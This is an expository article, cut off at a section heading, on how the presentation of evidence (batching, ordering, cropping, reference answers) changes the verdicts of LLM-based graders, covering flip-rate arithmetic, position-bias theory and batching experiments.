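# How the presentation of evidence changes the verdicts of automated graders

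## What an automated grader is shown and how its verdicts are checked

An automated grader is a machine-learning model, today usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, that gives a verdict on a piece of work. The work may be an exam answer, a comment on social media, a reply from another model, or a trajectory, which is the record of what an AI agent did on a computer. The verdict may be a label, a score or a choice between answers. Papers also call such a model a judge, a verifier, a labeler or an autograder. Whoever writes the prompt that presents the evidence to the model has to decide how many items to include, in what order, at what length and with what help. These decisions make up the presentation format, and they can change the verdict even though they change neither the work nor the question about it. Designers often treat them as routine details.

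The practice took its current form with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers with human votes. Some of those answers were to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

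### Uses, oversight and cost

In reinforcement learning, the grader's verdict serves as the reward, so training makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well. Where no program can check an answer, as with medical advice, a grader scores it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical questions with each of five graders, using the same rubrics throughout. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the model scored 0.257 before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterward, depending on the grader. The best grader produced about twice the improvement of the worst. The experiment varied only the grader, not the format, but it shows that differences between verdicts affect the model trained on them.

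Graders also label and filter training data, rate models on benchmarks and help agents choose their next step, according to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). After deployment, a grader can monitor for harmful actions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the economic reason for automating this work. Human review of every action would cost too much, especially for very capable systems, and a cheaper model can check far more actions. The paper adds that cheap graders are less accurate than expensive oversight and usually weaker than the systems they check.

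All this belongs to a research problem called scalable oversight, which has two definitions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), following a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, defines it as supervising models effectively with limited resources and bandwidth. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. Presentation format bears mostly on the first definition, because compressing the evidence makes limited resources go further.

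Evidence is under pressure to be compressed because models process text and images as tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of a picture, and cost rises with the number of tokens. Each call, meaning one prompt and one response, repeats the same instructions, and long evidence adds to the cost. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which research reports average 7,100 tokens and the trajectories of coding agents average 49,400. Checking one such coding trajectory against twenty criteria, with a separate call for each, would take about a million tokens. The obvious ways to save money are to put several questions or items into one call and to shorten the trajectory.

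### One answer from scan to verdict

*Bounding Boxes to Improve Small Language Model Performance on Vision-Based Grading Tasks* (McGinness, 2026) uses a question from the 2025 Australian Physics Olympiad that asks which force makes a person accelerate and decelerate with each step on flat ground. The answer is friction. A student writes the word by hand, and a scanner turns the exam into a landscape A3 image of two pages. The image contains the answer along with the student's other answers, any scribbles, and a large drawing of a snail just below the question.

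The designer first has to choose how much of the image to send. The answer was in nearly the same place in every scan, so McGinness could crop it automatically with a bounding box large enough to include words written off to the side. Averaged over eight models, with a prompt for the mark alone, cropping reduced the combined input and output from 1,463 tokens to 679 and the computation from 41 trillion operations to 17 trillion. Answers are less predictably placed in homework than on an exam form, so a model may have to find them before they can be cropped. *HG-Bench* (2026) tests this step by giving a model the pages in order and asking for the coordinates of a box around each complete answer, with smaller boxes for the steps if a solution has several. A misplaced box would remove evidence before the grader received it.

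The grader also receives the text of the prompt. McGinness directed the grader to the answer near the top of the page and asked for a 1 if the student had written "friction", "friction force" or something similar, and otherwise a 0. A student who crossed out "friction" and wrote something else was to get 0. The list of accepted wordings serves as a reference answer, which is a correct or model answer that the grader can compare with the student's. University exams need a more detailed prompt. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) uses a prompt containing an image stitched together from the student's answer, the question, a reference answer, one criterion, a description of each level of achievement and the maximum mark. A designer could also include graded examples, which are other students' answers with the marks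 they received.

In single-item grading, each call to the grader contains one student's answer. In item batching, the designer puts several students' answers, say 25, into one call, gives the instructions once, and asks for a separate mark for each answer. Someone then has to choose which answers go together and in what order, or assign them at random. In criterion batching, the call covers only one student's answer but asks about several criteria.

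*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that grading answers in batches can change the verdict on a short answer. A science test question asked how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition. One student wrote, a little clumsily, that the optimum lies in the range, and a human marked this correct. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, also marked it correct when it graded the answer alone. The prompt stated that each answer stands on its own, but the model marked this one partly correct in two random batches of 25 and correct in a third, each time with high confidence. Neither renaming the items nor rewording the instruction changed the verdict in the batch where Xie and Alanwar tried both. On the paper's two harder tasks, randomly reassigning answers to batches changed between 11% and 22% of decisions in the five main models.

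Finally, a program extracts the verdict from the model's output. For the friction question, it takes the last digit the model writes. The university-exam grader has to return a score and a justification in a fixed format, and a parser recovers the score even when the output breaks off early.

### Rearranging, removing and adding evidence

The choices in this chain fall into three kinds, and a changed verdict means something different in each.

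Rearranging evidence removes none of it. This includes batching and any change in the order of items, answers or criteria. Batching puts new text around each answer, but the other answers in the batch are not evidence about that one. If the student wrote "friction", the mark should be the same in every batch and at every position. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two arrangements has produced a wrong verdict, even when nobody knows which verdict is right.

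The effect of removing evidence is harder to interpret. A designer may crop an image, keep only a few of an agent's hundreds of screenshots, or truncate a long trajectory. If the verdict then changes, the cut may have removed the decisive part, or it may have removed a distraction, such as the snail, in which case the new verdict may well be the better one.

Additions include reference answers, graded examples and highlights that mark the relevant region. Designers usually want these to change verdicts for the better. But the grader may follow the hint and neglect the work itself, for instance by rejecting a correct answer that differs from the reference. Additions also raise the cost that compression is meant to reduce. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three examples of good judgments, each call became four times as expensive.

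### Pointwise and pairwise grading

Li and colleagues write grading as $R = J(C_1, \dots, C_n)$, where $J$ is the grader, the $C_i$ are the candidates and $R$ is the result. In pointwise grading, the grader gives a single candidate an absolute score or label, as with the friction answer. In pairwise grading, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In listwise grading, it compares more than two. Item batching looks like listwise grading, but the grader is asked to judge each item independently rather than compare them.

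*RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that pairwise grading is central to collecting preferences, while reward models, rubrics and feedback to students call for pointwise scores. Pointwise scores are likely to fluctuate more than comparisons when the grading model changes. In pairwise grading, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten chatbots make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Pairwise grading can also introduce position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The swap test checks for this bias by judging each pair in both orders.

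### Measures of a grader's verdicts

Most measures compare the grader's verdict with a human label. Answers labeled "correct" count as positive and all others as negative. A true positive (TP) is a correct answer that the grader passes, and a false negative (FN) is a correct answer that it fails. A true negative (TN) is a wrong answer that the grader fails, and a false positive (FP) is a wrong answer that it passes.

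| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | Which kind of error occurs |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Errors on positive cases |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | Errors on negative cases |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of TP / (TP + FN) and TN / (TN + FP) | How common each class is |
| AUROC | Chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half | Where the pass mark lies |
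| Cohen's kappa | $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, with $p_o$ the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance | Which rater is right |
| Flip rate | Share of items whose decision differs between two formats | Which verdict is right |

Balanced accuracy matters when one class dominates. If 90 of 100 agent runs succeed, a grader that passes everything has an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the scores rank the cases. A format that raised every score by one point would not change the AUROC, but it could make many more answers pass.

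Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and people also use it for human raters. Two groups of annotators independently labelled the 2,458 cases in the benchmark of Peng and colleagues and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.808. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, since (0.904 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.808. The two groups differed on nearly one case in ten before Peng and colleagues settled the disagreements, which matters whenever human labels are used as the standard.

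### How equal accuracy can hide changed verdicts

Comparing a grader's accuracy before and after a switch to a cheaper format can miss most of the changes in its verdicts. Suppose that a grader marks 100 students' answers to the friction question in two formats, A and B, and makes 20 errors in each, so its accuracy is 80% both times. It misjudges 12 answers in both formats, 8 others only in A, and another 8 only in B, so 16 students get a different mark when the format changes.

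Xie and Alanwar state the general rule. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the error rates in the two formats and $e_{AB}$ the share of items on which both err. With two possible verdicts, the decisions differ exactly where one format errs and the other does not. Format A alone errs on $e_A - e_{AB}$ of the items and format B alone on $e_B - e_{AB}$, so

$$\text{flip rate} = e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}.$$

In the example, the flip rate is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.16. With the same accuracy, it could range from zero, if all the errors coincided, to 40%, if none did. Xie and Alanwar measured error rates of 20–38%, at which equal accuracy would allow any flip rate from zero to a maximum of 41–74%, depending on the case. With three or more possible verdicts, the formula gives only a lower bound, because two wrong verdicts can differ from each other.

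Accuracy can never change by more than the flip rate, so a format that flips 2% of decisions moves accuracy by at most 2 points. A designer can therefore measure flips to limit how much accuracy could have changed, without human labels. However, a small change in accuracy does not mean that few decisions flipped.

A flipped verdict can be either a correction or a new error. In the example, moving from A to B corrects eight verdicts and makes eight others wrong, which leaves the total number of correct verdicts unchanged. A benchmark that reports only an average over thousands of answers may therefore be little affected. The flips matter more when individual verdicts have consequences, as they do for the eight students who lose a mark or for a monitor that has to stop one particular harmful run.

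### What each study design can establish

Formal analysis derives what can happen from how a model computes its output. For example, when a language model writes the twelfth verdict of a batch, its input includes the other answers and its own eleven earlier verdicts, and nothing in the standard architecture blocks their influence. This proves that they can affect the verdict, but only an experiment can measure how much.

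A controlled experiment on format varies one feature of the layout and keeps the items, the model and the question fixed. Good experiments also measure a baseline, such as how often verdicts flip when the items are renamed, because almost any change to a prompt shifts verdicts a little. Flips beyond that baseline can be attributed to the format. Without human labels, researchers cannot tell which format gives better verdicts.

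Comparing a grader's verdicts with human labels can show whether they are correct, within the limits of the labels and the task. The labels in McGinness were unusually consistent because the human markers had no discrepancies on the friction question, but 126 answers to a question with a one-word answer are weak evidence about the grading of essays or agent trajectories. If a study reports only accuracy, readers can't tell whether individual verdicts flipped when the presentation changed.

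Comparing complete grading systems helps a buyer choose between two products, but it seldom shows why one did better, because the pipelines tend to differ in model, prompt and selection of evidence at once. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* uses one prompt and one parser for every model, but reports that differences in preprocessing and training still limit what its comparison can isolate.

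Evidence about deployed practice comes from vendors' guides and companies' own accounts, which show what people do but rarely how well it works. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that no documented case is known of a frontier laboratory using the protocols from scalable-oversight research in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 contributors from laboratories, governments and universities helped to write, reports that developers already automate safety evaluation and oversight with their internal models. Both can be true, because developers can hand oversight to a model without using any of the protocols that researchers have proposed for doing it safely. The *Consensus* adds that this automation makes it harder for the companies to understand whether their oversight works.

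## Formal analysis of why surroundings can change a verdict

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which generate text one token at a time and compute each token from everything before it. When one grades a batch, all the answers come before the first mark, so even that mark can depend on the last answer.

Xie and Alanwar express this as a product of probabilities. Let a batch contain $k$ items, and let $a_j$ be the text of the item in slot $j$ and $v_j$ the verdict on it. Then

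$$P(v_1, \dots, v_k \mid a_1, \dots, a_k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} P(v_j \mid a_1, \dots, a_k, v_1, \dots, v_{j-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one verdict, given all the texts and the verdicts already written. If the model graded each item on its own, the factor would reduce to $P(v_j \mid a_j)$. Otherwise, an item's neighbors can influence its verdict through their texts (the text channel) or through the verdicts the model has already given them (the verdict channel). Only the text channel can affect the first verdict.

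To test the two channels, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote the mark for one answer. They replaced either the neighbors' texts or the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, left everything else in place, and read the model's probabilities for the next mark. Each replacement alone changed some decisions in all five main models.

The effects of the two channels, texts and verdicts, do not simply add up. If each channel added a separate amount to a hidden score, the two natural combinations, with texts and verdicts from the same batch, could not both make a pass more likely than both mixed combinations do, or both make it less likely. This happened in 8.7% of cases, by more than 0.2 in probability, and numerical noise can explain at most about a third of those cases. The effect therefore cannot be divided into fixed shares for texts and verdicts.

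### Separability

The context of an item consists of its slot $s$, the set $N$ of other items in the batch (its membership), and the order $\omega$ in which those neighbors appear. Xie and Alanwar call a grader separable if $Y_i(c) = Y_i(c')$ for every item $i$ and any two contexts $c$ and $c'$, where $Y_i(c)$ is the verdict on item $i$ in context $c$. Causal inference has a similar assumption, called no interference, under which one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome. Separability also rules out any effect of the item's own slot.

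A weaker version of separability applies only to pass-or-fail decisions. A grader that moves an answer from "incorrect" to "partly correct" when the surroundings change is not separable, but its decisions may still be separable if both marks count as a fail.

Counting flips between random partitions tests separability without human labels. If item $i$ passes in a share $p_i$ of all contexts, two independent random partitions give it different decisions with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. An answer that passes in 90% of contexts flips 18% of the time, and one that passes in half of them flips 50%. The expected flip rate is the average of this probability over all items, and it is zero only if every decision is separable. Processing several prompts together on a graphics chip introduces small numerical differences, so even a separable grader may show a few flips.

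### Order, slot and membership

A new random partition changes all three parts of the context at once. To measure them separately, Xie and Alanwar redrew some parts and kept the others. The flip rates in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Change to the original batch | Parts redrawn | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the item's slot, shuffle its neighbors | Order | 8% |
| Shuffle the whole batch | Order, slot | 12% |
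| Keep the item's slot, bring in new neighbors | Order, membership | 11% |
| Draw a new random partition | Order, slot, membership | 14% |

A new partition differs from a shuffle of the whole batch only by also changing the membership, so membership by itself accounts for 14 − 12 = 2 points. The slot by itself similarly accounts for 14 − 11 = 3 points. Order accounts for 8, including any interaction with the other parts. The remaining point is an interaction between slot and membership, which arises if, for example, a harsh set of neighbors matters only late in the batch.

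The method is a standard variance decomposition, because the variance of a pass-or-fail decision is half its flip rate. It works because a random partition draws slot, membership and order independently, and it assumes nothing about how the model grades. The figure for order is harder to obtain than the others. Xie and Alanwar could hold only five of the 25 slots fixed while shuffling the rest. One of the five was the first slot, where verdicts change less often, so they had to reweight the results.

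### Why small shifts in scores flip many decisions

To connect flips with scores, Xie and Alanwar use a threshold model. Each item has a hidden score in each context, and it passes if the score exceeds a cut-off. Scores follow a normal distribution, and $D$ is the share of their variance that comes from the context. The scores of one item in two independent contexts then have correlation $1 - D$. If the cut-off lies at the median, so that half the items pass,

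$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi}.$$

The formula has a geometric explanation. Two normal scores with correlation $\rho$ behave like the positions of one random point along two axes that meet at an angle of $\arccos \rho$. The positions have opposite signs when the point lies in a fraction $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of all directions.

If the context supplies 1% of the variance, the flip rate is $\arccos(0.99)/\pi$, or 4.5%. If it supplies 10%, the flip rate is $\arccos(0.9)/\pi$, or 14.4%. Ten times the variance produces only about three times the flips, because for small $D$ the formula is close to $\sqrt{2D}/\pi$. The square root arises because a context can flip only the items whose scores lie within a certain distance of the cut-off, and that distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the context's effect, which is the square root of its variance.

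Fewer items lie near the cut-off when it is away from the median. If the cut-off is one standard deviation from the median, the same 1% of variance flips about 2.7% of decisions.

Unlike the flip rate, the loss in AUROC is roughly proportional to the variance that context contributes. Suppose scores averaged over many contexts would give an AUROC of 0.800. If context supplies 1% of the variance among items with the same label, the AUROC under the threshold model is 0.799, and if it supplies 10%, the AUROC is 0.788. With a cut-off midway between the average scores of the two classes, the corresponding flip rates are about 4% and 12%. A designer who looked only at the AUROC could easily dismiss the drop of 0.012 as harmless.

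### What voting can remove

One remedy is to grade the items several times and take the majority. In a method called BatchPrompt, each vote covers the same batch in a new random order. This redraws order and slot but keeps the membership. Over $m$ reorderings, the share of votes in favor of a pass has variance

$$V_N + \frac{G}{m},$$

where $V_N$ is the variance due to membership alone and $G$ is the variance due to everything that a reordering redraws. In the invented example, $V_N$ is 0.01 and $G$ is 0.06. Nine reorderings reduce the variance from 0.07 to about 0.017, and no number of them can bring it below 0.01.

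Flips fall more slowly than variance because the flip rate depends on the square root of the variance. A majority vote also discards how far each score lay from the cut-off. In Xie and Alanwar's model, a majority vote over nine reorderings would leave 42–45% of flips even if membership had no effect, whereas averaging the scores would leave 34–37%. Membership does have an effect, and 52–60% of flips remained when the nine-vote majority was measured.

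Taking votes from different random partitions also averages out the effect of batch membership. The majority converges to the verdict the item receives in most batches, which may differ from the verdict it receives alone. Suppose an answer passes alone but in only 30% of random batches. The probability of contradicting the single-item verdict rises from 70% with one batch to 78% with a majority of three and 95% with a majority of fifteen. If the answer instead passes in 70% of batches, fifteen votes reduce the probability of disagreement from 30% to 5%.

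Xie and Alanwar use "bias of batching" to mean the disagreement between batched and single-item grading that would remain even with unlimited votes. Because this bias is measured against single-item verdicts rather than correct labels, a "biased" verdict may be the right one.

Three random partitions are enough to estimate a minimum for this bias without the threshold model. The designer takes the share of items on which all three batches contradict the single-item verdict and subtracts an allowance for chance. To get the allowance, the designer finds the share of items that pass in exactly one of the three batches and the share that pass in exactly two, then takes a third of the smaller share. If all three batches contradict the single-item verdict on 6% of items, while 9% pass once and 12% pass twice, the estimated minimum is 6 − 9/3 = 3%.

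### Where the threshold model misses

The decomposition and the long-run results of voting assume little more than that the partitions are random. The arccosine formula also assumes that scores are normal and that the context adds the same variance to every item. With finitely many items and contexts, these assumptions can hold only approximately.

Xie and Alanwar compared the model's predictions with patterns of decisions they had not fitted it to. The average errors were mostly below one point but were not random. When they refitted the model to fifteen batches, the share of items with mixed decisions was 1.8 points higher than predicted, and majority votes flipped slightly less often than predicted. A likely reason is that the context matters more for some items than for others.

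The choice of cut-off causes a larger discrepancy. If all the levels of a scale came from one normal score, $D$ would be the same at every cut-off, but the largest estimate for a given grader was 1.4–2.8 times the smallest for harmful comments and 3.2–5.2 times for star ratings of reviews. For one larger model, Gemma-4-31B, the estimated variance of the interaction between slot and membership on short answers was clearly negative. A variance cannot be negative, so Xie and Alanwar did not decompose that model's results. The formula is therefore better at explaining why small shifts in scores cause many flips than at predicting the flip rate on a new task.

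### Explanations for position effects

The decomposition measures how much order and slot matter, but it does not explain why a model favors one position over another. Most explanations start from attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, trace position bias to causal attention, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and to position encodings, which add information about where each token stands. The transformer's other operations treat a token the same way wherever it is.

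Wang and colleagues tested this diagnosis by changing both components. They let the answers in a prompt attend to one another in both directions and assigned positions by relevance instead of prompt order. They proved that the output then does not depend on the order of the answers, and graders gained 8 to 10 percentage points on pairs of reasoning answers. Such a grader still need not be separable, because the answers can influence one another, so the verdict can depend on which answers are in the prompt.

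In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a bias toward the start of the input. Under causal attention, the first token influences later tokens both directly and through every token in between, and each layer adds more of these indirect paths. In a network with only attention layers, the influence of token $j$, for $j > 1$, is at most $C(1-(j-1)\epsilon)^t$ after $t$ layers, where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. This bound approaches zero as layers are added, leaving only the first token's influence.

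Position encodings that favor nearby tokens have the opposite effect. For one common type with decay strength $m$, influence after $t$ layers peaks about $t/(e^m - 1)$ tokens back. With $m = 0.5$, that is about 15 tokens after 10 layers and 46 after 30.

Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small attention networks that had to retrieve a label from eight pairs of items and labels. Deeper networks favored early items more, as the theory predicts. Large language models often use information from the middle of a long input less well than information from either end, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". The small networks showed this pattern only when the training data favored the first and last positions, which suggests that data as well as architecture can produce it.

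In large models, tokens after the first also keep some influence. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this to residual connections, which carry each token's representation past the attention layer unchanged and so preserve the influence of recent tokens. The influence profile they calculate is often U-shaped, with both ends higher than the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its average distance from the measured profile was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

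*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) objects that calculations based on attention show how a model routes information internally, not how much a token affects the prediction. The match with measured influence partly answers this objection, but Herasimchyk and colleagues measured influence on the next token of ordinary text and left the link to task failures for future work. It is still a conjecture that weak use of the middle of the input explains changed verdicts in a batch of 25.

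Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) provide more direct evidence about graders in *Opening LLM Judges*. In 41 open models that compared pairs of answers, they switched off individual attention heads, units that work in parallel within an attention layer. Disabling the heads that contributed most to position bias reduced it by 33–54%, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3%. Disabling heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%. Part of the bias therefore depends on a small set of heads, although the experiment does not show how training gave them this role.

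Another proposal is that graders fall back on position when they can hardly tell two answers apart. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) suggests this after a test in which four models chose between summaries of similar length. In seven of eight combinations of model and layout, the model favored the summary next to the source article, whether the article came before or after the summaries. A fixed preference for the first answer cannot explain that. But the pairs on which verdicts reversed were barely more similar than the others, with an average similarity of 0.876 against 0.868. Zarei and colleagues reply that nearly all the pairs were close paraphrases, so the fallback remains an untested interpretation.

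Two effects known from psychology may also explain why verdicts change in batches. One is contrast: people rate an item relative to the range of items they have seen, so a mediocre answer may look worse among good ones. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence of this effect when language models judge the relevance of documents. They also cite evidence of anchoring, in which a score already in the prompt pulls the next one toward it. Their own edits confirm that neighbors' texts and earlier verdicts both matter, but counting changed decisions is not enough to distinguish contrast from anchoring.

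## Experiments that grade the same items in different batches

To find out how often a change of batch changes a verdict, Xie and Alanwar gave language models 2,000 items for each of three tasks. In the harm task, the models rated English social-media comments from 0 to 4, and a rating of 2 (insults and harassment aimed at a person) or higher flagged the comment. In the short-answer task, they compared students' science answers with a reference answer and marked them incorrect, partly correct or correct, and only "correct" counted as a pass. In the star task, they read Yelp reviews and predicted how many stars the customer had given, and the decision was whether the customer gave at least four.

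The main experiment used five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each model graded every item alone, then graded all the items three more times, each time split randomly into batches of 25. For each batch, it wrote a single JSON object that paired each item's key with a digit. The models always wrote the most probable next token, so random sampling could not cause flips.

Xie and Alanwar ran baselines that kept each item in the same slot with the same neighbors. They renamed the keys, reworded the instruction, and ran the same prompts one at a time instead of together on the graphics chip. Before the main runs, they set a criterion for the short-answer and star tasks. In at least three of the five models, a new partition had to change more decisions than the largest baseline, with the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference at 2 points or more.

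### How many decisions changed

The table gives the share of decisions that changed between two random partitions, with the largest baseline in parentheses.

| Model | Harmful comments | Short answers | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% (4.6%) | 12.9% (4.7%) | 3.9% (2.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% (6.2%) | 11.7% (4.6%) | 3.6% (1.7%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% (4.4%) | 10.7% (4.2%) | 2.9% (1.4%) |
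| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7% (5.9%) | 21.7% (8.4%) | 3.5% (2.1%) |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% (6.5%) | 15.6% (8.0%) | 2.9% (1.3%) |

Regrouping the items into different batches changed about one in seven decisions on harm and short answers, on average. All five models met the criterion on short answers, but none did on star ratings. Stars are much easier to predict, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.72–0.83 on the other tasks. Regrouping still changed the predicted number of stars for 16–21% of reviews, but most of these changes were between neighboring ratings on the same side of the cut-off, such as four and five stars.

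A model's confidence only weakly predicts whether its verdict will flip. In the earlier example about the range of tolerance, Qwen3-4B gave "correct" a probability of 0.97 when it graded the answer alone, but gave "partly correct" probabilities of 1.00 and 0.85 in two batches. On harm and short answers, items that a model was confident about when it graded them alone flipped between partitions 6–21% of the time, compared with 14–38% for items it was unsure about.

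Much of the disagreement with single-item decisions remained when the batch size was cut from fifty items to five. Decisions differed on 12–23% of items in batches of fifty and on 9–16% in batches of five.

### Flag rates that accuracy does not register

On harm and short answers, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 compared with single-item grading. The change was larger than chance would explain in six of the ten combinations of model and task, but the differences were small enough that the batched grading would probably have passed most ordinary accuracy checks.

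The share of flagged comments changed much more. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of the 2,000 comments when it graded them alone and 31% in batches, a drop of about 360 comments. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, rose from 0.827 to 0.835. Granite flagged 59% alone and 43% in batches, and its AUROC also rose slightly. A platform that switched to batches to save money would act on far fewer comments, even though the usual test would show a small improvement.

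The direction of the shift depends on the model. In an earlier run on 2,000 random comments from the same collection, Gemma-4-E4B flagged 58% of the comments that targeted a race when it graded them one at a time and 35% when it graded them in batches. GLM-4-9B flagged more in batches, 55% compared with 49%. A correction that works for one grader could therefore make another worse.

### What in the batch changes the verdict

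Most flips came from how a batch was arranged rather than which items were in it. Xie and Alanwar attributed 62–80% of flips to the order of the neighbors, 5–17% to the item's own slot, and at most 14% to membership alone.

The first slot was the most stable. When the item stayed in place and its neighbors changed order, 4.0% of decisions changed in the first slot and about 10–12% in the other slots tested. Only the neighbors' texts can affect the first verdict, so the difference suggests that earlier verdicts account for much of the effect later in the batch.

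Xie and Alanwar tested this directly with edits inside a generation. They used 200 items per task and placed each item first in the middle of a batch and then at the end. On the harm and short-answer tasks, replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing only the neighboring items' texts changed 9–26%.

Replacing both at once changed 9–22%, which was always less than the sum of the separate effects and often less than either one. One likely reason is that verdicts that do not match the texts above them affect the model more than a consistent batch does. Part of the effect of each single replacement may therefore come from the mismatch it created.

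Further edits showed that the content of the earlier verdicts matters. Lowering each of them by one level changed 8–54% of decisions, while replacing them with the verdicts the model gives the same neighbors when it grades them alone changed only 2–12%.

### The limits of voting and of single-item grading

Grading each batch nine times, in random orders, and taking the majority verdict still left more than half of the flips between two partitions. Three orders left 71–76% of them, and five left 60–69%.

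Voting over different partitions did not recover the single-item verdicts. Verdicts from one random batch differed from them on 10.9–19.8% of decisions, and the majority verdict from fifteen batches still differed on 8.4–17.8%. For Gemma-4-E4B and Granite on harm, about half of this disagreement arose because batched grading flagged fewer comments. That half disappeared when Xie and Alanwar moved the cut-off so that batched grading flagged as many comments as single-item grading. In the other combinations, most of the disagreement concerned particular items and remained after the adjustment.

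When the majority verdict from fifteen batches differed from the single-item verdict, however, the majority verdict matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. In one of those four, it matched on 83% of the disputed items. Only two verdicts were possible, so the single-item verdict matched on the rest.

Rewording the instruction also changed 3–8% of single-item verdicts. After the cut-off was adjusted, single-item grading disagreed with the majority of thirteen batches on 10.4% of decisions, about as often as a single batch disagreed with the majority of thirteen others (11.0%). Grading an item alone thus seems to be one more context that influences verdicts in its own way. Equal treatment is a stronger reason to use it than accuracy, since every student's answer is graded in the same context, unaffected by other students' answers.

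### Larger models and a closed one

A repeat of the core experiment tested four open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on harm and short answers. A new partition changed from 5.9% of decisions (Gemma-4-31B on short answers) to 14.6% (Qwen3-32B on harm). These rates were 4.2–9.1 percentage points above the largest baseline. Qwen3-8B had a rate of 15.5% on the same harm comments, so four times the parameters made little difference there.

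On harm, batching raised these larger models' AUROC against human labels by 0.011–0.057, so a check against those labels would even have favored batching. When the models graded comments alone, they gave many of them the same level, and these ties lowered the AUROC. If the score is instead the average level implied by the model's probabilities, which produces no ties, batching hardly changes the AUROC.

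Xie and Alanwar had first noticed the effect in Jev 1.13, a closed model that moderated Chinese video comments. On two public test sets, grading sixteen comments per request instead of one changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions, while rerunning the same batches changed only 1.7% and 1.5%. The model answers separately for each comment against a shared context, so its earlier verdicts cannot influence later ones. The text of the other comments must therefore be enough to change a decision.

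The main results come from fairly small models, three English tasks, one prompt template and JSON output. With a reworded template, a new partition still changed 6–21% of decisions on harm and short answers. The effect could differ with other output formats, such as one in which the model explains each verdict before giving it.

### Screening papers for reviews

An independent study found similar flip rates when models screened papers for systematic reviews, where a wrong verdict can remove evidence from the review. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had two models decide from titles and abstracts which papers to include in five software-engineering reviews. Screening 20 papers per call instead of one changed 5.6–26.7% of decisions by the open model Llama-3.3-70B and 1.3–14.0% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini,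 depending on the review.

One of the reviews had 2,048 candidate papers, of which 71 were relevant. Batching raised Llama's F2, which combines precision and recall but weights recall more heavily, from 0.37 to 0.46. It corrected 29 decisions by including relevant papers that single-item screening had missed, but it made 85 others wrong by adding 72 irrelevant papers and dropping 13 relevant ones. Plain accuracy therefore fell by almost 3 points, while F2 rose because finding a relevant paper counts for much more than including an irrelevant one. A team that reads every included paper afterward may still prefer batching, but it could not tell from F2 alone that 13 relevant papers had been dropped.

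Hida and colleagues used only one arrangement of the batches and ran each condition once, so their flips combine the effect of batching with chance variation from that arrangement and run. They also tested adding a sentence to the prompt that stated what share of the papers was relevant, which can serve as a rough baseline. In single-item screening, this sentence changed 0.9–2.3% of Llama's decisions, far fewer than batching did.

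The evidence for GPT-5-mini is weaker. The same sentence changed up to 6.3% of its single-item decisions and up to 9.3% of its batched ones. Hida and colleagues also report using a temperature of 0, which removes most randomness from a model's output, but *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini runs only at a temperature of 1. Some of the changed decisions may therefore be random.

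### Ranking documents for a search

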